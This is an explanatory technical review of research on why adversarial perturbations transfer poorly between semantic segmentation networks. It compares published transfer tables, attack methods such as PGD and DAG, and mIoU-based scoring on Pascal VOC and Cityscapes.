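# Why adversarial examples transfer poorly between semantic segmentation networks

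## Segmentation networks, adversarial perturbations and how transfer is measured

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label, such as road, person or sky, to every pixel of an image. Driving systems, medical imaging and remote sensing all use it, and neural networks now do it well. Like image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, these networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are pixel changes too small to see that still ruin the output. Someone who knows a network's weights can compute such a perturbation, and the changed image is called an adversarial example.

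An attacker without access to a network's weights can compute the perturbation on another network, the surrogate, and apply it to the network under attack, the target. Transfer is the damage the perturbation does to the target, while the white-box result is the damage it does to the surrogate. Perturbations transfer between image classifiers often enough to make attacks on unseen systems practical, but early studies found much weaker transfer between segmentation networks. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, disputed how fundamental that weakness is, and its cause is still debated. Researchers have blamed differences in the scales at which networks process an image, the dilated convolutions and context modules that segmentation networks add to classifiers, and perturbations that overfit the surrogate's loss.

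### From classifier to segmentation network

Most segmentation networks begin as image classifiers. A convolutional classifier passes the image through many layers of small filters, and the grid of features shrinks along the way. Its last layers, called fully connected layers, discard position and produce one score per class. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, observed that a fully connected layer is equivalent to a convolution whose filter covers its whole input. A classifier rewritten this way accepts an image of any size and returns a coarse grid of predictions. AlexNet, an early classifier, gives one prediction for a 227 × 227 pixel image and a 10 × 10 grid of predictions for a 500 × 500 pixel image.

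Long and colleagues then replaced the final classification layer with one that gives 21 scores per grid position, one for each class in their dataset, and used interpolation to enlarge the grid to the size of the image. They trained the whole network further, starting from the classifier's weights, with a loss at every pixel. The result is the fully convolutional network (FCN). The simplest version makes one prediction for every 32 pixels in each direction, so its outlines are coarse. Adding connections to earlier layers reduces the spacing to 8 pixels, and later papers call that version FCN8s.

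The backbone, or feature extractor, is the part that comes from the classifier. Common backbones are VGG-16 and the ResNets, whose names end in the number of layers (ResNet-50, ResNet-101). Two segmentation networks may share a backbone and differ in everything after it, and the shared backbone makes transfer between them easier. *FSPGD* (Park, Park and Shin, 2025) excludes such pairs from its experiments, but other researchers include them.

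PSPNet adds a context module after the backbone to combine information from a wide area of the image. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2016) noticed in *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* that an FCN labelled a boat on a river as a car, because the boat looked like one and the network made too little use of the river. Their pyramid pooling module averages the backbone's features over the whole image and within each region of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 grids, then joins these averages to the original features before the final prediction. The backbone is a ResNet with dilated convolutions, whose filters sample spaced-out positions and so cover a wider area with no extra parameters.

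The DeepLab family gets its context from dilation itself. *DeepLab* (Chen, Papandreou and colleagues, 2016) introduced atrous spatial pyramid pooling (ASPP), which runs several dilated, or "atrous", convolutions with different spacings side by side on the same features. A separate statistical step, a conditional random field, then sharpened the outlines. *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Chen, Papandreou and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepLabv3, which dropped that step and added an average over the whole image to ASPP. DeepLabv3+ has a further stage that recovers detail near boundaries.

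Newer designs replace the convolutional backbone with a transformer, a network whose layers let distant parts of the image influence one another directly. *SegFormer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combines a transformer that produces features at several scales with a very lightweight final stage. Mask2Former predicts a set of regions, each with one class label, and derives the pixel labels from them.

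Most of the measurements come from two datasets. Pascal VOC 2012 contains internet photographs labelled with 20 object classes and a background class, and its validation set has 1,449 images. Cityscapes contains street scenes from 50 cities, taken in good weather, with 19 classes and 500 validation images of 1024 × 2048 pixels. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the Pascal VOC validation set, while Cityscapes labels road, buildings and sky as separate classes, and this difference affects scores.

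### FGSM, PGD and the per-pixel loss

Training lowers a network's loss by adjusting its weights. An attack raises the loss by adjusting the image. For a classifier the usual loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$:

$$L_{\text{cls}}(x,y) = -\log p(y)$$

A segmentation network outputs probabilities at each of the $H \times W$ pixels. Writing $p_i(y_i)$ for the probability of the correct class at pixel $i$, the standard loss is the average

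$$L(x,y) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{HW} -\log p_i(y_i)$$

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, makes a single move. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, shows for every colour value whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. FGSM changes each value by the full perturbation budget $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

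The budget is the largest change allowed to any value, often 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 3% of the range. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(x_t,y))\right)$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit, and values must also remain valid colours. Park and colleagues take 20 steps of size 2 with $\epsilon = 8$, starting from a random point within the limit. Gu and colleagues start from the clean image and call the procedure BIM; other researchers call it iterative FGSM. The name matters less than the number of steps, which ranges from about 10 into the thousands.

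Attacks with the same budget can change an image by quite different amounts, because the budget only sets a maximum. *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio of its adversarial images, a logarithmic measure of closeness to the original. With DeepLabv3 as the surrogate on Pascal VOC, it is 30.2 decibels for FGSM and 39.7 for ten steps of PGD, which correspond to typical changes of about 7.9 and 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by almost the full budget, whereas PGD moves many values back and forth and leaves them close to where they started. A method that transfers better than PGD at the same $\epsilon$ may do so partly because its perturbation is larger.

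The formulas for a classifier and a segmentation network differ only in the loss, but the problems are quite different. An image of 513 × 513 pixels, a usual size for Pascal VOC, gives a loss with 263,169 terms, compared with one for a classifier. The same perturbation has to work for all of them, and each colour value affects the predictions at many pixels, some of which may require it to change in opposite directions. The factor $1/HW$ makes no difference, because the sign function removes scale. But averaging gives every pixel's loss equal weight, even if the network already mislabels that pixel. An attack on a segmentation network can also succeed partially, for example by erasing a cyclist from the prediction while leaving the road unchanged, whereas an attack on a classifier either changes the label or fails.

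All this describes an untargeted attack, which tries only to make the output wrong. A targeted attack tries to produce a particular wrong output, such as a street without pedestrians. It replaces the correct labels $y$ with the attacker's chosen labels $y_t$ and steps down the loss:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(x_t,y_t))\right)$$

For segmentation, $y_t$ is a complete label map. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, used the class that the network considered least likely. They scored the attack by the general loss of accuracy, so a perturbation could do well on their measure without producing the chosen labels. (A targeted attack has nothing to do with the target network, which is simply the network under test.)

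### Mean intersection over union

The share of correctly labelled pixels is a poor score for segmentation because large regions dominate it. The standard alternative is to compute the intersection over union (IoU) for each class and take the mean over all classes (mIoU). A class's IoU is the number of pixels the network correctly labels as that class, divided by the number assigned to that class in the prediction, the true labels or both.

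Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 80 of road and 20 of car. The network labels 10 of the car pixels correctly, labels the other 10 as road, and labels 5 road pixels as car. For car, the intersection is 10 and the union is 20 + 5 = 25, an IoU of 40%. For road, the intersection is 75 and the union is 80 + 10 = 90, an IoU of 83.3%. The mIoU is 61.7%. If an attack then makes the network label every pixel as road, the IoU is 80% for road and 0% for car, and the mIoU falls to 40%, even though 80% of the pixels still have the right label.

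An attack that turned every Pascal VOC image into pure background would still leave an mIoU of 3.5%, because the background class would have an IoU of about 74% and the other 20 classes would have zero. Small errors at object boundaries also lower mIoU only slightly. Long and colleagues shrank the true label maps by a factor of 8 and enlarged them again, which blurs every boundary, and the result still scored 96.4%. At a factor of 32 it scored 86.1%. A perturbation that only roughens the edges of objects will therefore barely lower mIoU.

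### Three ways to report transfer

Networks differ in clean accuracy, so an mIoU under attack means little without the clean mIoU beside it. Arnab and colleagues divide the adversarial mIoU by the clean mIoU and call the result the IoU ratio. A ratio of 100% means no damage, and lower values mean more. He and colleagues report 1 minus this ratio as a success rate. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, subtract the adversarial mIoU from the clean mIoU and call the difference, in percentage points, an attack success rate.

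On Pascal VOC, Park and colleagues computed PGD perturbations on a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone and tested them on a target PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone. The target's mIoU fell from 78.39 to 54.73.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU ratio | 54.73 / 78.39 | 69.8% | Arnab and colleagues |
| Success rate | 1 − 54.73 / 78.39 | 30.2% | He and colleagues |
| Difference | 78.39 − 54.73 | 23.66 points | Song and colleagues |

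The same perturbations reduced the surrogate's own mIoU from 80.22 to 7.72, an IoU ratio of 9.6%. Researchers who study transfer try to explain gaps like the one between 9.6% and 69.8%.

Of the three measures, the difference in points is the hardest to compare across networks. A drop of 20 points would leave Park and colleagues' FCN, with a clean mIoU of 59.80, at an IoU ratio of 67%, and their DeepLabv3 with ResNet-101, with a clean mIoU of 82.88, at 76%. Papers also use the name "success rate" for different measures. Song and colleagues report a success rate of 37.93 for PGD perturbations transferred from an FCN to a DeepLabv3+ on Pascal VOC. Under He and colleagues' definition, that would mean an IoU ratio of 62%, but Song and colleagues' figure is a drop in points from a clean mIoU of 75.62, so the ratio is 49.8%. Published ratios are also worth recomputing. In one entry, He and colleagues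 pair an mIoU of 0.5379 with a success rate of 0.1302, but the clean mIoU implied by neighbouring rows, about 0.78, gives a success rate of 0.31.

From here on, this report uses the IoU ratio and converts other results to it. The ratio partly corrects for differences in clean scores between papers. For a PSPNet with ResNet-50 on Pascal VOC, Song and colleagues report a clean mIoU of 71.5, Gu and colleagues 78.6, and Park and colleagues 80.2. Some of this spread comes from training and some from test procedure, since resizing an image or labelling it in overlapping tiles changes the score. Differences of a few points in IoU ratio between papers therefore deserve little weight. Song and colleagues also found that random Gaussian noise lowered their DeepLabv3+ target's score by about 2.5 points, so a perturbation that did not transfer at all would give a ratio near 97% rather than 100%.

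All of these measures are based on mIoU and share one of its flaws. mIoU is usually computed by adding up each class's pixels over the entire dataset before dividing, so large objects count more than small ones. Suppose one photograph contains a bird of 9,000 pixels and another a bird of 100. If an attack makes the network miss the small bird completely but leaves the large one perfectly segmented, the dataset-wide IoU for birds is 9,000/9,100, or 98.9%, while the average of the two images' scores is 50%.

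Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity found this in practice in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (European Conference on Computer Vision, 2024). They ran ten white-box attacks on each image and kept the most damaging result. The choice of average made no difference for ordinary networks, whose mIoU fell to about zero either way, but it mattered for a family of networks that other researchers had hardened by training them on adversarial examples. For the smallest of these on Pascal VOC, the dataset-wide mIoU fell from 72.09 to 32.79, an IoU ratio of 45%, while the image-by-image mIoU fell from 74.07 to 13.20, a ratio of 18%. In the predicted label maps, small birds had disappeared while a large one had mostly survived. Transferred perturbations, like attacks on hardened networks, usually do only partial damage, so the two averages can differ for them too.

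## Transfer tables: attacks made on one segmentation network and tested on others

The most direct way to measure transfer is to compute perturbations on each of several trained networks and run all the networks on the resulting images. The results go in a table with a row for each surrogate, the network used to compute the perturbations, and a column for each target, the network being tested. Entries where the surrogate and target are the same network are white-box results. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) built one of the earliest such tables for segmentation in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, using their own attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG).

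### The DAG attack

DAG treats every pixel as a separate classification problem. For each image the attacker draws a random reshuffling of the classes in which no class keeps its place, so that "dog" might become "train" and "person" might become "boat". This gives every pixel $t_n$ a correct class $l_n$ and a wrong class $l'_n$. Writing $f_c(X,t_n)$ for the network's raw score for class $c$ at that pixel, before conversion to a probability, the attacker tries to lower

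$$L(X) = \sum_{n} \left[ f_{l_n}(X,t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X,t_n) \right]$$

Lowering this sum weakens the correct class and strengthens the wrong one. At each step $m$ the attacker finds the set $\mathcal{T}_m$ of pixels that the network still labels correctly, adds up their gradients, and rescales the total:

$$r_m = \sum_{t_n \in \mathcal{T}_m} \left[ \nabla f_{l'_n}(X_m,t_n) - \nabla f_{l_n}(X_m,t_n) \right], \qquad X_{m+1} = X_m + \frac{0.5}{\lVert r_m \rVert_\infty}\, r_m$$

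The rescaling limits the change in each pixel value to 0.5 per step, on the 0 to 255 scale. The attack ends when no pixels are left in $\mathcal{T}_m$, or after 200 steps. On average it needed 32 steps against an FCN built on AlexNet and 54 against one built on VGG-16.

DAG differs from PGD in two ways that affect transfer. It drops a pixel from the sum as soon as the network mislabels it, whereas PGD with the standard loss keeps trying to increase that pixel's loss. DAG also has no perturbation budget and stops as soon as the surrogate fails, so its perturbations are very small. For the VGG-16 network, the size that Xie and colleagues report corresponds to a typical change of about 0.4 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with about 2.6 for the ten-step PGD perturbations that He and colleagues computed on DeepLabv3. They also left pixels whose true class is background out of the attack.

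### Transfer across training sets and across architectures

Xie and colleagues had two copies of each FCN, one trained on 9,610 images (set A) and one on 10,582 (set B). They added two DeepLab networks as targets only, and tested everything on 736 validation images from Pascal VOC. Converted to IoU ratios, in percent, their results are:

| Surrogate | FCN AlexNet, A | FCN AlexNet, B | FCN VGG-16, A | FCN VGG-16, B | DeepLab VGG-16 | DeepLab ResNet-101 |
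|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN AlexNet, A | 8 | 16 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| FCN AlexNet, B | 11 | 8 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| FCN VGG-16, A | 96 | 97 | 6 | 24 | 64 | 97 |
| FCN VGG-16, B | 96 | 97 | 19 | 6 | 66 | 97 |

Attacks transfer well between two copies of the same architecture and almost not at all between networks with different backbones. The DeepLab with a VGG-16 backbone falls in between. It shares its backbone with the VGG-16 FCNs but uses dilated convolutions and was trained separately, and it keeps about 65% of its score under perturbations made on those FCNs.

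The test across training sets is a weak one because both sets extend Pascal VOC and probably share many images. Xie and colleagues also tested transfer between copies of an object detector, which draws boxes around objects, trained on sets with no images in common. Perturbations made for one copy cut the other's accuracy from 56.03 to 25.40, so the transfer does not depend on shared training images.

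In the comparison with detectors, a shared backbone helped perturbations transfer more than a shared task did. On a set of 687 images, perturbations from a VGG-16 detector reduced the VGG-16 FCN's IoU from 54.87 to 43.06, an IoU ratio of 78%. Perturbations from the AlexNet FCN, which does the same task as the target, left the ratio at 99%.

Xie and colleagues took the weak transfer between architectures to mean that different architectures produce roughly orthogonal perturbations, so that adding one network's perturbation hardly changes another network's output. They summed the perturbations from the AlexNet and VGG-16 FCNs. The sum fooled both FCNs about as well as the separate perturbations had, but it left the ResNet-101 DeepLab at 96%. As a control, they shuffled the rows and columns of the summed perturbations, which keeps their size but destroys their pattern, and every network then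 scored within a tenth of a point of its clean score.

The 97% and 99% entries come from very faint perturbations, and later results suggest that this explains much of why they are so high. He and colleagues ran DAG for ten steps on a VGG-16 FCN, and the resulting perturbations, with a typical size of about 1.9, left a DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101 at 71%. Their PGD perturbations from the same surrogate had a typical size of about 3.7 and left it at 38%. Xie and colleagues used different networks, and PGD differs from DAG in more than perturbation size, but damage rises steadily with size across the three measurements.

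DAG results also vary between implementations. When Park and colleagues ran DAG on Pascal VOC, their surrogate, a PSPNet with ResNet-50, still scored 82%, while a VGG-16 target dropped further, to 65%. The same attack brought the DeepLabv3 surrogate used by He and colleagues down to 17%. Park and colleagues' DAG rows are best left out of any comparison, because an attack that barely works on its own surrogate provides little evidence about transfer.

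### PGD between DeepLab, PSPNet and FCN

Later researchers mostly used PGD with a budget of 8, which makes their tables easier to compare. He et al. ran it for ten steps on three networks per dataset. The table below gives their IoU ratios in percent; a dash marks a network they did not use on that dataset.

| Dataset | Surrogate | DeepLabv3 ResNet-50 | DeepLabv3+ ResNet-101 | FCN VGG-16 | DeepLabv3+ MobileNet |
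|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | DeepLabv3 ResNet-50 | 12 | 54 | 87 | – |
| Pascal VOC | DeepLabv3+ ResNet-101 | 47 | 13 | 87 | – |
| Pascal VOC | FCN VGG-16 | 26 | 38 | 5 | – |
| Cityscapes | DeepLabv3 ResNet-50 | 1 | 39 | – | 55 |
| Cityscapes | DeepLabv3+ ResNet-101 | 27 | 2 | – | 53 |
| Cityscapes | DeepLabv3+ MobileNet | 61 | 71 | – | 2 |

MobileNet is a small backbone designed for phones. The network has 2.2 million parameters with MobileNet, compared with 23.5 million with ResNet-50, 42.5 million with ResNet-101 and 134.5 million with VGG-16.

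The architecture and the backbone both change between most pairs in that table. Jia, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *TranSegPGD*, used a tidier set of four networks on Pascal VOC, crossing two architectures with two backbones. TranSegPGD is an attack with a modified loss, but they also ran plain PGD as a baseline, for 20 steps of size 2:

| Surrogate | PSPNet ResNet-50 | PSPNet ResNet-101 | DeepLabv3 ResNet-50 | DeepLabv3 ResNet-101 |
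|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet ResNet-50 | 6 | 47 | 6 | 48 |
| PSPNet ResNet-101 | 40 | 4 | 40 | 7 |
| DeepLabv3 ResNet-50 | 5 | 41 | 5 | 42 |
| DeepLabv3 ResNet-101 | 40 | 6 | 39 | 4 |

Attacks transfer between PSPNet and DeepLabv3 with almost no loss of strength when the two share a backbone. Perturbations made on DeepLabv3 reduced the mIoU of the PSPNet with ResNet-50 to 4.04, slightly lower than the 4.60 from its own perturbations. When the backbones differ in depth, the target keeps around 40 to 48% of its score, whether or not the architectures also differ. So the differences between PSPNet's pyramid pooling and DeepLabv3's ASPP do not by themselves block transfer. Gu and colleagues had also compared networks with shared backbones, but those experiments belong with the ones on dilated convolutions and context modules.

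Park and colleagues tested attacks only on networks whose backbone differed from the surrogate's. For a ResNet-50 surrogate, the targets are the two networks with ResNet-101 and an FCN with VGG-16. For a ResNet-101 surrogate, they are the two networks with ResNet-50 and the same FCN. Park and colleagues used the same PGD settings as Jia and colleagues. The Cityscapes columns follow the revised version of Park and colleagues' paper.

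| Surrogate | VOC: itself | VOC: PSPNet | VOC: DeepLabv3 | VOC: FCN VGG-16 | Cityscapes: itself | Cityscapes: PSPNet | Cityscapes: DeepLabv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet ResNet-50 | 10 | 70 | 72 | 76 | 3 | 29 | 29 |
| DeepLabv3 ResNet-50 | 12 | 68 | 68 | 78 | 3 | 34 | 33 |
| PSPNet ResNet-101 | 13 | 69 | 69 | 79 | 3 | 15 | 19 |
| DeepLabv3 ResNet-101 | 12 | 74 | 69 | 79 | 3 | 24 | 25 |

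The two Pascal VOC tables differ widely on transfer from PSPNet with ResNet-50 to PSPNet with ResNet-101. Jia and colleagues measured 47% and Park and colleagues 70%, with the same attack, budget, step size and number of steps, and with clean scores less than two points apart. The difference must come from the weights or from how the two groups trained the networks and prepared the images. Jia and colleagues' clean score for the ResNet-50 PSPNet, 78.55, rounds to the 78.6 that Gu and colleagues reported, and Jindong Gu is an author of both papers. The Jia and Gu studies may well share a set of weights, in which case their results would not be independent.

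Entries also change when one group repeats its own experiment. An earlier version of Park and colleagues' paper gave 33% for the same PSPNet pair on Cityscapes, and the revision gives 29%. The other three Cityscapes entries for ResNet-50 surrogates with ResNet-101 targets also fell by four or five points, while the clean scores stayed the same.

### Stronger transfer on Cityscapes

Perturbations transfer better on Cityscapes than on Pascal VOC in every study here that tested ResNet surrogates on both. Park et al. found a large gap, with 70% on Cityscapes against 29% on Pascal VOC for the PSPNet pair above, and 69% against 15% in the opposite direction. He et al. found a smaller gap, with 54% against 39% from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, and 47% against 27% in reverse.

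On Cityscapes, Jia and colleagues tested a variant of PGD with momentum, which adds a running total of earlier gradients to each step, but not plain PGD. Attacks made with this variant on PSPNet with ResNet-50 left PSPNet with ResNet-101 at 38% on Pascal VOC and 22% on Cityscapes. Gaps of 10 to 20 points between the two datasets are typical. Park and colleagues' gap is larger mainly because attacks transferred unusually poorly between their Pascal VOC networks.

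Song and colleagues ran PGD on two targets as a baseline for their own attack, SegTrans. They name the architectures of the surrogates in this comparison but not the backbones. The SegTrans scores match other results in the same paper to the second decimal, so we can infer that the surrogates had ResNet-50 backbones for the first target and MobileNet backbones for the second. DeepLabv1 is an early DeepLab model with dilated convolutions but no ASPP.

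| Target | Surrogate | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ ResNet-101 | FCN ResNet-50 | 50 | 31 |
| DeepLabv3+ ResNet-101 | PSPNet ResNet-50 | 48 | 40 |
| DeepLabv3+ ResNet-101 | DeepLabv1 ResNet-50 | 52 | 32 |
| PSPNet ResNet-50 | FCN MobileNet | 67 | 69 |
| PSPNet ResNet-50 | DeepLabv1 MobileNet | 65 | 66 |
| PSPNet ResNet-50 | DeepLabv3+ MobileNet | 79 | 74 |

The Cityscapes advantage appears again with ResNet surrogates, at 8 to 20 points. It disappears with MobileNet surrogates, which transfer poorly on both datasets. The MobileNet surrogate used by He and colleagues did about as badly on Cityscapes, leaving its ResNet targets at 61% and 71%. A researcher who tested only MobileNet surrogates would conclude that the dataset makes no difference.

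The size of the perturbation does not explain the gap. The PGD perturbations that He and colleagues made with ResNet surrogates were practically the same size on the two datasets, as were Song and colleagues'. An all-background prediction still scores 3.5 points of mIoU on Pascal VOC, which may add a little to the gap, but the gap in Park and colleagues' results is more than ten times that size.

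Other explanations are harder to rule out. Cityscapes images are much larger, and they all show similar streets, so two networks trained on them may learn more similar features than networks trained on varied internet photographs. Cityscapes also has small and rare classes, such as poles and traffic signs, which count as much in mIoU as road does and whose predictions may be easy to disrupt. None of these studies varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed. He and colleagues conclude that transferability should be discussed together with the dataset.

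### Asymmetry between surrogate and target

Attacks can transfer much better from one network to another than in the opposite direction. The largest asymmetry is between ResNet and VGG backbones. In He and colleagues' Pascal VOC results, perturbations from either ResNet network left the VGG-16 FCN at 87%, while perturbations from the FCN left the ResNet networks at 26% and 38%. These figures contradict He and colleagues' conclusion that attacks made on networks with residual connections, such as ResNets, transfer better to networks without them than the other way round.

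Some of this asymmetry comes from perturbation size. PGD perturbations made on the FCN had a typical size of about 3.7, compared with 2.6 for those made on the ResNet networks. With FGSM, whose perturbations hardly vary in size, the gap between DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50 and the FCN shrinks from 61 points to 20. The gap is still in the same direction (71% from ResNet to VGG, 51% from VGG to ResNet), so size doesn't explain all of the asymmetry. One-step and many-step attacks also differ in other ways, which are covered in the experiments on attack length.

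Other studies confirm that a VGG-16 network is a hard target for ResNet surrogates. Park and colleagues found it the least damaged target for every surrogate on Pascal VOC, and in the first version of their paper it kept 48% and 49% on Cityscapes, well above the ResNet targets. Jia and colleagues' momentum attack from a ResNet-50 PSPNet left the VGG-16 FCN at 53%, compared with 38% for the ResNet-101 PSPNet. There is much less evidence for transfer from VGG to ResNet. It comes from He and colleagues' PGD results and from Xie and colleagues' very faint DAG perturbations, which left a ResNet-101 target at 97%.

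There is a smaller asymmetry between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Attacks made on ResNet-101 did more damage to ResNet-50 than the reverse in He and colleagues' results on both datasets, Jia and colleagues' results on Pascal VOC and Park and colleagues' results on Cityscapes. Either ResNet-101 is a better surrogate or ResNet-50 is a weaker target. If ResNet-101 were the better surrogate, its perturbations should also do more damage to networks outside the pair, but they do not. He and colleagues' two ResNet surrogates both left the VGG-16 FCN at 87%, and left the MobileNet network at 55% and 53%. In Park and colleagues' results, the ResNet-101 surrogates were, if anything, slightly worse against the FCN. The ResNet-50 networks are therefore probably easier to damage.

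This also weakens He and colleagues' suggestion that attacks made on larger networks transfer better. ResNet-101 has nearly twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, but attacks made on it transfer no better to outside targets. The suggestion rests on VGG-16 and MobileNet, which differ from the ResNets in much more than size.

### Confounded differences in the tables

The difficulty with VGG-16 and MobileNet applies to nearly every pair above. When He and colleagues move from DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50 to an FCN with VGG-16, they change the backbone, the presence of residual connections, the dilated convolutions, the ASPP module and the parameter count at once. The two networks also differ in weights and clean accuracy. The 87% entry is the joint effect of all these differences. Attributing it to any one of them, such as scale or dilation, would require an experiment that changes only that one.

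Jia and colleagues' four networks come closest to such an experiment. Their results suggest that a shared backbone helps attacks transfer, but they don't show whether the shared architecture or shared starting weights are responsible. A PSPNet and a DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50 may both have begun training from the weights of the same public ImageNet classifier, and transfer between them may be strong only because training for segmentation changed those weights little. Two ResNet-50 segmentation networks built on separately trained classifiers would settle the question, but none of these tables contains such a pair. Xie and colleagues' two copies of each FCN probably started from the same classifier too, so they don't settle it either.

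Architecture names also don't specify input size. He et al. trained on crops of 513 × 513 pixels for Pascal VOC and 768 × 768 for Cityscapes, then tested at 513 × 513 and the full 1024 × 2048, respectively. A network with the same architecture name in another paper may have been trained on objects at a different size, which matters if mismatched scales are one cause of weak transfer.

Finally, most of these tables compare transferred attacks with white-box attacks, which bring the IoU ratio close to zero. Almost any transfer looks poor by that standard, including one that leaves a ratio of 50% or 70%. Perturbations also lose much of their effect when transferred between image classifiers. Showing that segmentation networks are unusual would require attacking classifiers with the same backbones and budget, and none of these tables includes such a comparison.

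## Matched comparisons with image classifiers

In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018), Xiao, Deng and colleagues trained segmentation networks and image classifiers with the same architectures and attacked both. Perturbations transferred well between the classifiers but hardly at all between the segmentation networks. The researchers concluded that the segmentation task, rather than any particular architecture, makes transfer weak. Whether that follows depends on what they counted as transfer and which images they trained the classifiers on.

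### The "Hello Kitty" attack

The networks were dilated residual networks (DRNs), which are ResNets with dilated convolutions. Xiao and colleagues trained three copies of one of them, DRN-D-22, on Cityscapes. DRN-D-22 has 16.4 million parameters and a clean mIoU of 66.7. The copies differ only in their starting weights, so comparing them avoids most of the confounding in the transfer tables.

The attack was targeted, aiming to make the network output a label map in which the classes form a picture of Hello Kitty. Xiao and colleagues computed the perturbations with two methods, DAG and Houdini. For DAG, they used the Hello Kitty map in place of the randomly reshuffled classes that Xie and colleagues had used. Houdini's loss combines a term that reflects how confident the network is in its labels with the error measure of the task itself.

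The surrogate assigned the attacker's labels to at least 96% of the pixels in every adversarial image. The other two copies rarely produced the attacker's label map. Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with another DRN, with a network of a different design (deep layer aggregation, or DLA), and on BDD100K, a collection of driving videos. They also tried other label maps, including one class for the whole image and a street scene without cars. They concluded that perturbations from these attacks barely transfer, even between copies of one architecture.

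For the Hello Kitty map, they computed an mIoU that left out the pixels whose true label already matched the attacker's label. That exclusion only makes sense if the score measures agreement with the attacker's map, which is narrower than damage. They also dropped the 13 Cityscapes classes with the lowest IoU, leaving 6 of 19. Dropping the worst classes should raise the average, so it probably does not explain the low transfer.

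If a perturbation makes the second copy mislabel 80% of the pixels, but only 5% of them take the label the attacker chose, the attack fails on Xiao and colleagues' score even though most of the output is wrong. Xie and colleagues measured against the true labels, and their DAG perturbations left a second copy of the same FCN at an IoU ratio of only 11 to 24%. The two results are compatible because a network can lose its correct labels without acquiring the wrong ones the attacker wanted. Shared starting weights may also have helped Xie and colleagues' perturbations transfer. Scoring the Hello Kitty images against the true labels would show how much the perturbations damaged the other copies' output.

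### The classifier control

As a control, Xiao and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes). They used the DRN-D-22, DRN-C-26 and DLA-34 architectures, again training three copies of each with different starting weights. Adversarial examples made with iterative FGSM transferred at high rates between copies.

Xiao and colleagues also report classifier results for targeted attacks in their appendix, so the control matches the main experiment in this respect. Comparing targeted attacks on segmentation networks with untargeted attacks on classifiers would be unfair, because any wrong label counts as success in an untargeted attack.

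The comparison uses different images for the classifiers and the segmentation networks. MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are about 30 pixels wide and fall into ten classes, while Cityscapes images are 2,048 pixels wide and show whole streets. With ten classes, an attack that produced a random wrong label would hit the chosen one in one case out of nine. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, targeted attacks transfer far less. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) tested the Logit attack, which raises the network's raw score for the chosen class, against three transformer classifiers. The attack's average success rate ranged from 0.6% to 2.8%. With the paper's improved method, the range was 1.0% to 7.7%.

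Targeted transfer can therefore almost vanish among classifiers too. These ImageNet figures come from attacks on a different architecture from the surrogate's. Transfer between copies of one architecture would probably be higher, so the figures do not prove that Xiao and colleagues' control would have failed on ImageNet. But they make the high transfer on MNIST and CIFAR-10 a poor guide to classifiers in general. A more closely matched control would use DRN classifiers trained on ImageNet from different starting weights.

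The classifiers and the segmentation networks also probably received perturbations of different sizes. Iterative FGSM can use its whole perturbation budget, while DAG, as Xie and colleagues designed it, stops once it has fooled the surrogate.

The control gives some evidence that dilated convolutions, one suspected cause, do not prevent transfer on their own, at least on small images with few classes. DRN classifiers contain dilated convolutions, as DRN segmentation networks do, and perturbations still transferred between the classifiers. Xiao and colleagues suggested another cause, that a perturbation may concentrate on some region of the image while each network uses the surrounding context differently. They left that idea for later work, but they used context to detect adversarial images by comparing a network's labels for overlapping crops.

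### Accuracy and mIoU

Untargeted attacks avoid the problem of the chosen label map, but their effects are hard to compare between classifiers and segmentation networks. Researchers score classifiers by accuracy, the share of images labeled correctly, and segmentation networks by mIoU, and the two scores can differ greatly for the same kind of failure.

A network that labels every pixel of Pascal VOC as background has an mIoU of only 3.5%, but its pixel accuracy is 74% because that share of the pixels really is background. If an attack caused this output in a network with a clean mIoU of 78.55%, as one of the PSPNets that Gu and colleagues attacked had, the IoU ratio would be 4.5%. The attack would look almost perfect by IoU ratio but weak by pixel accuracy. By contrast, an ImageNet classifier that gave every image the same label would have an accuracy of 0.1%.

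Unequal class sizes cause most of that gap, but some of it remains when the classes are equally common. Let each class have $n$ examples and let the network label a share $a$ of them correctly. If the errors spread evenly, each class also receives $(1-a)n$ examples that belong elsewhere. Its IoU is then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{an}{n + (1-a)n} = \frac{a}{2-a}$$

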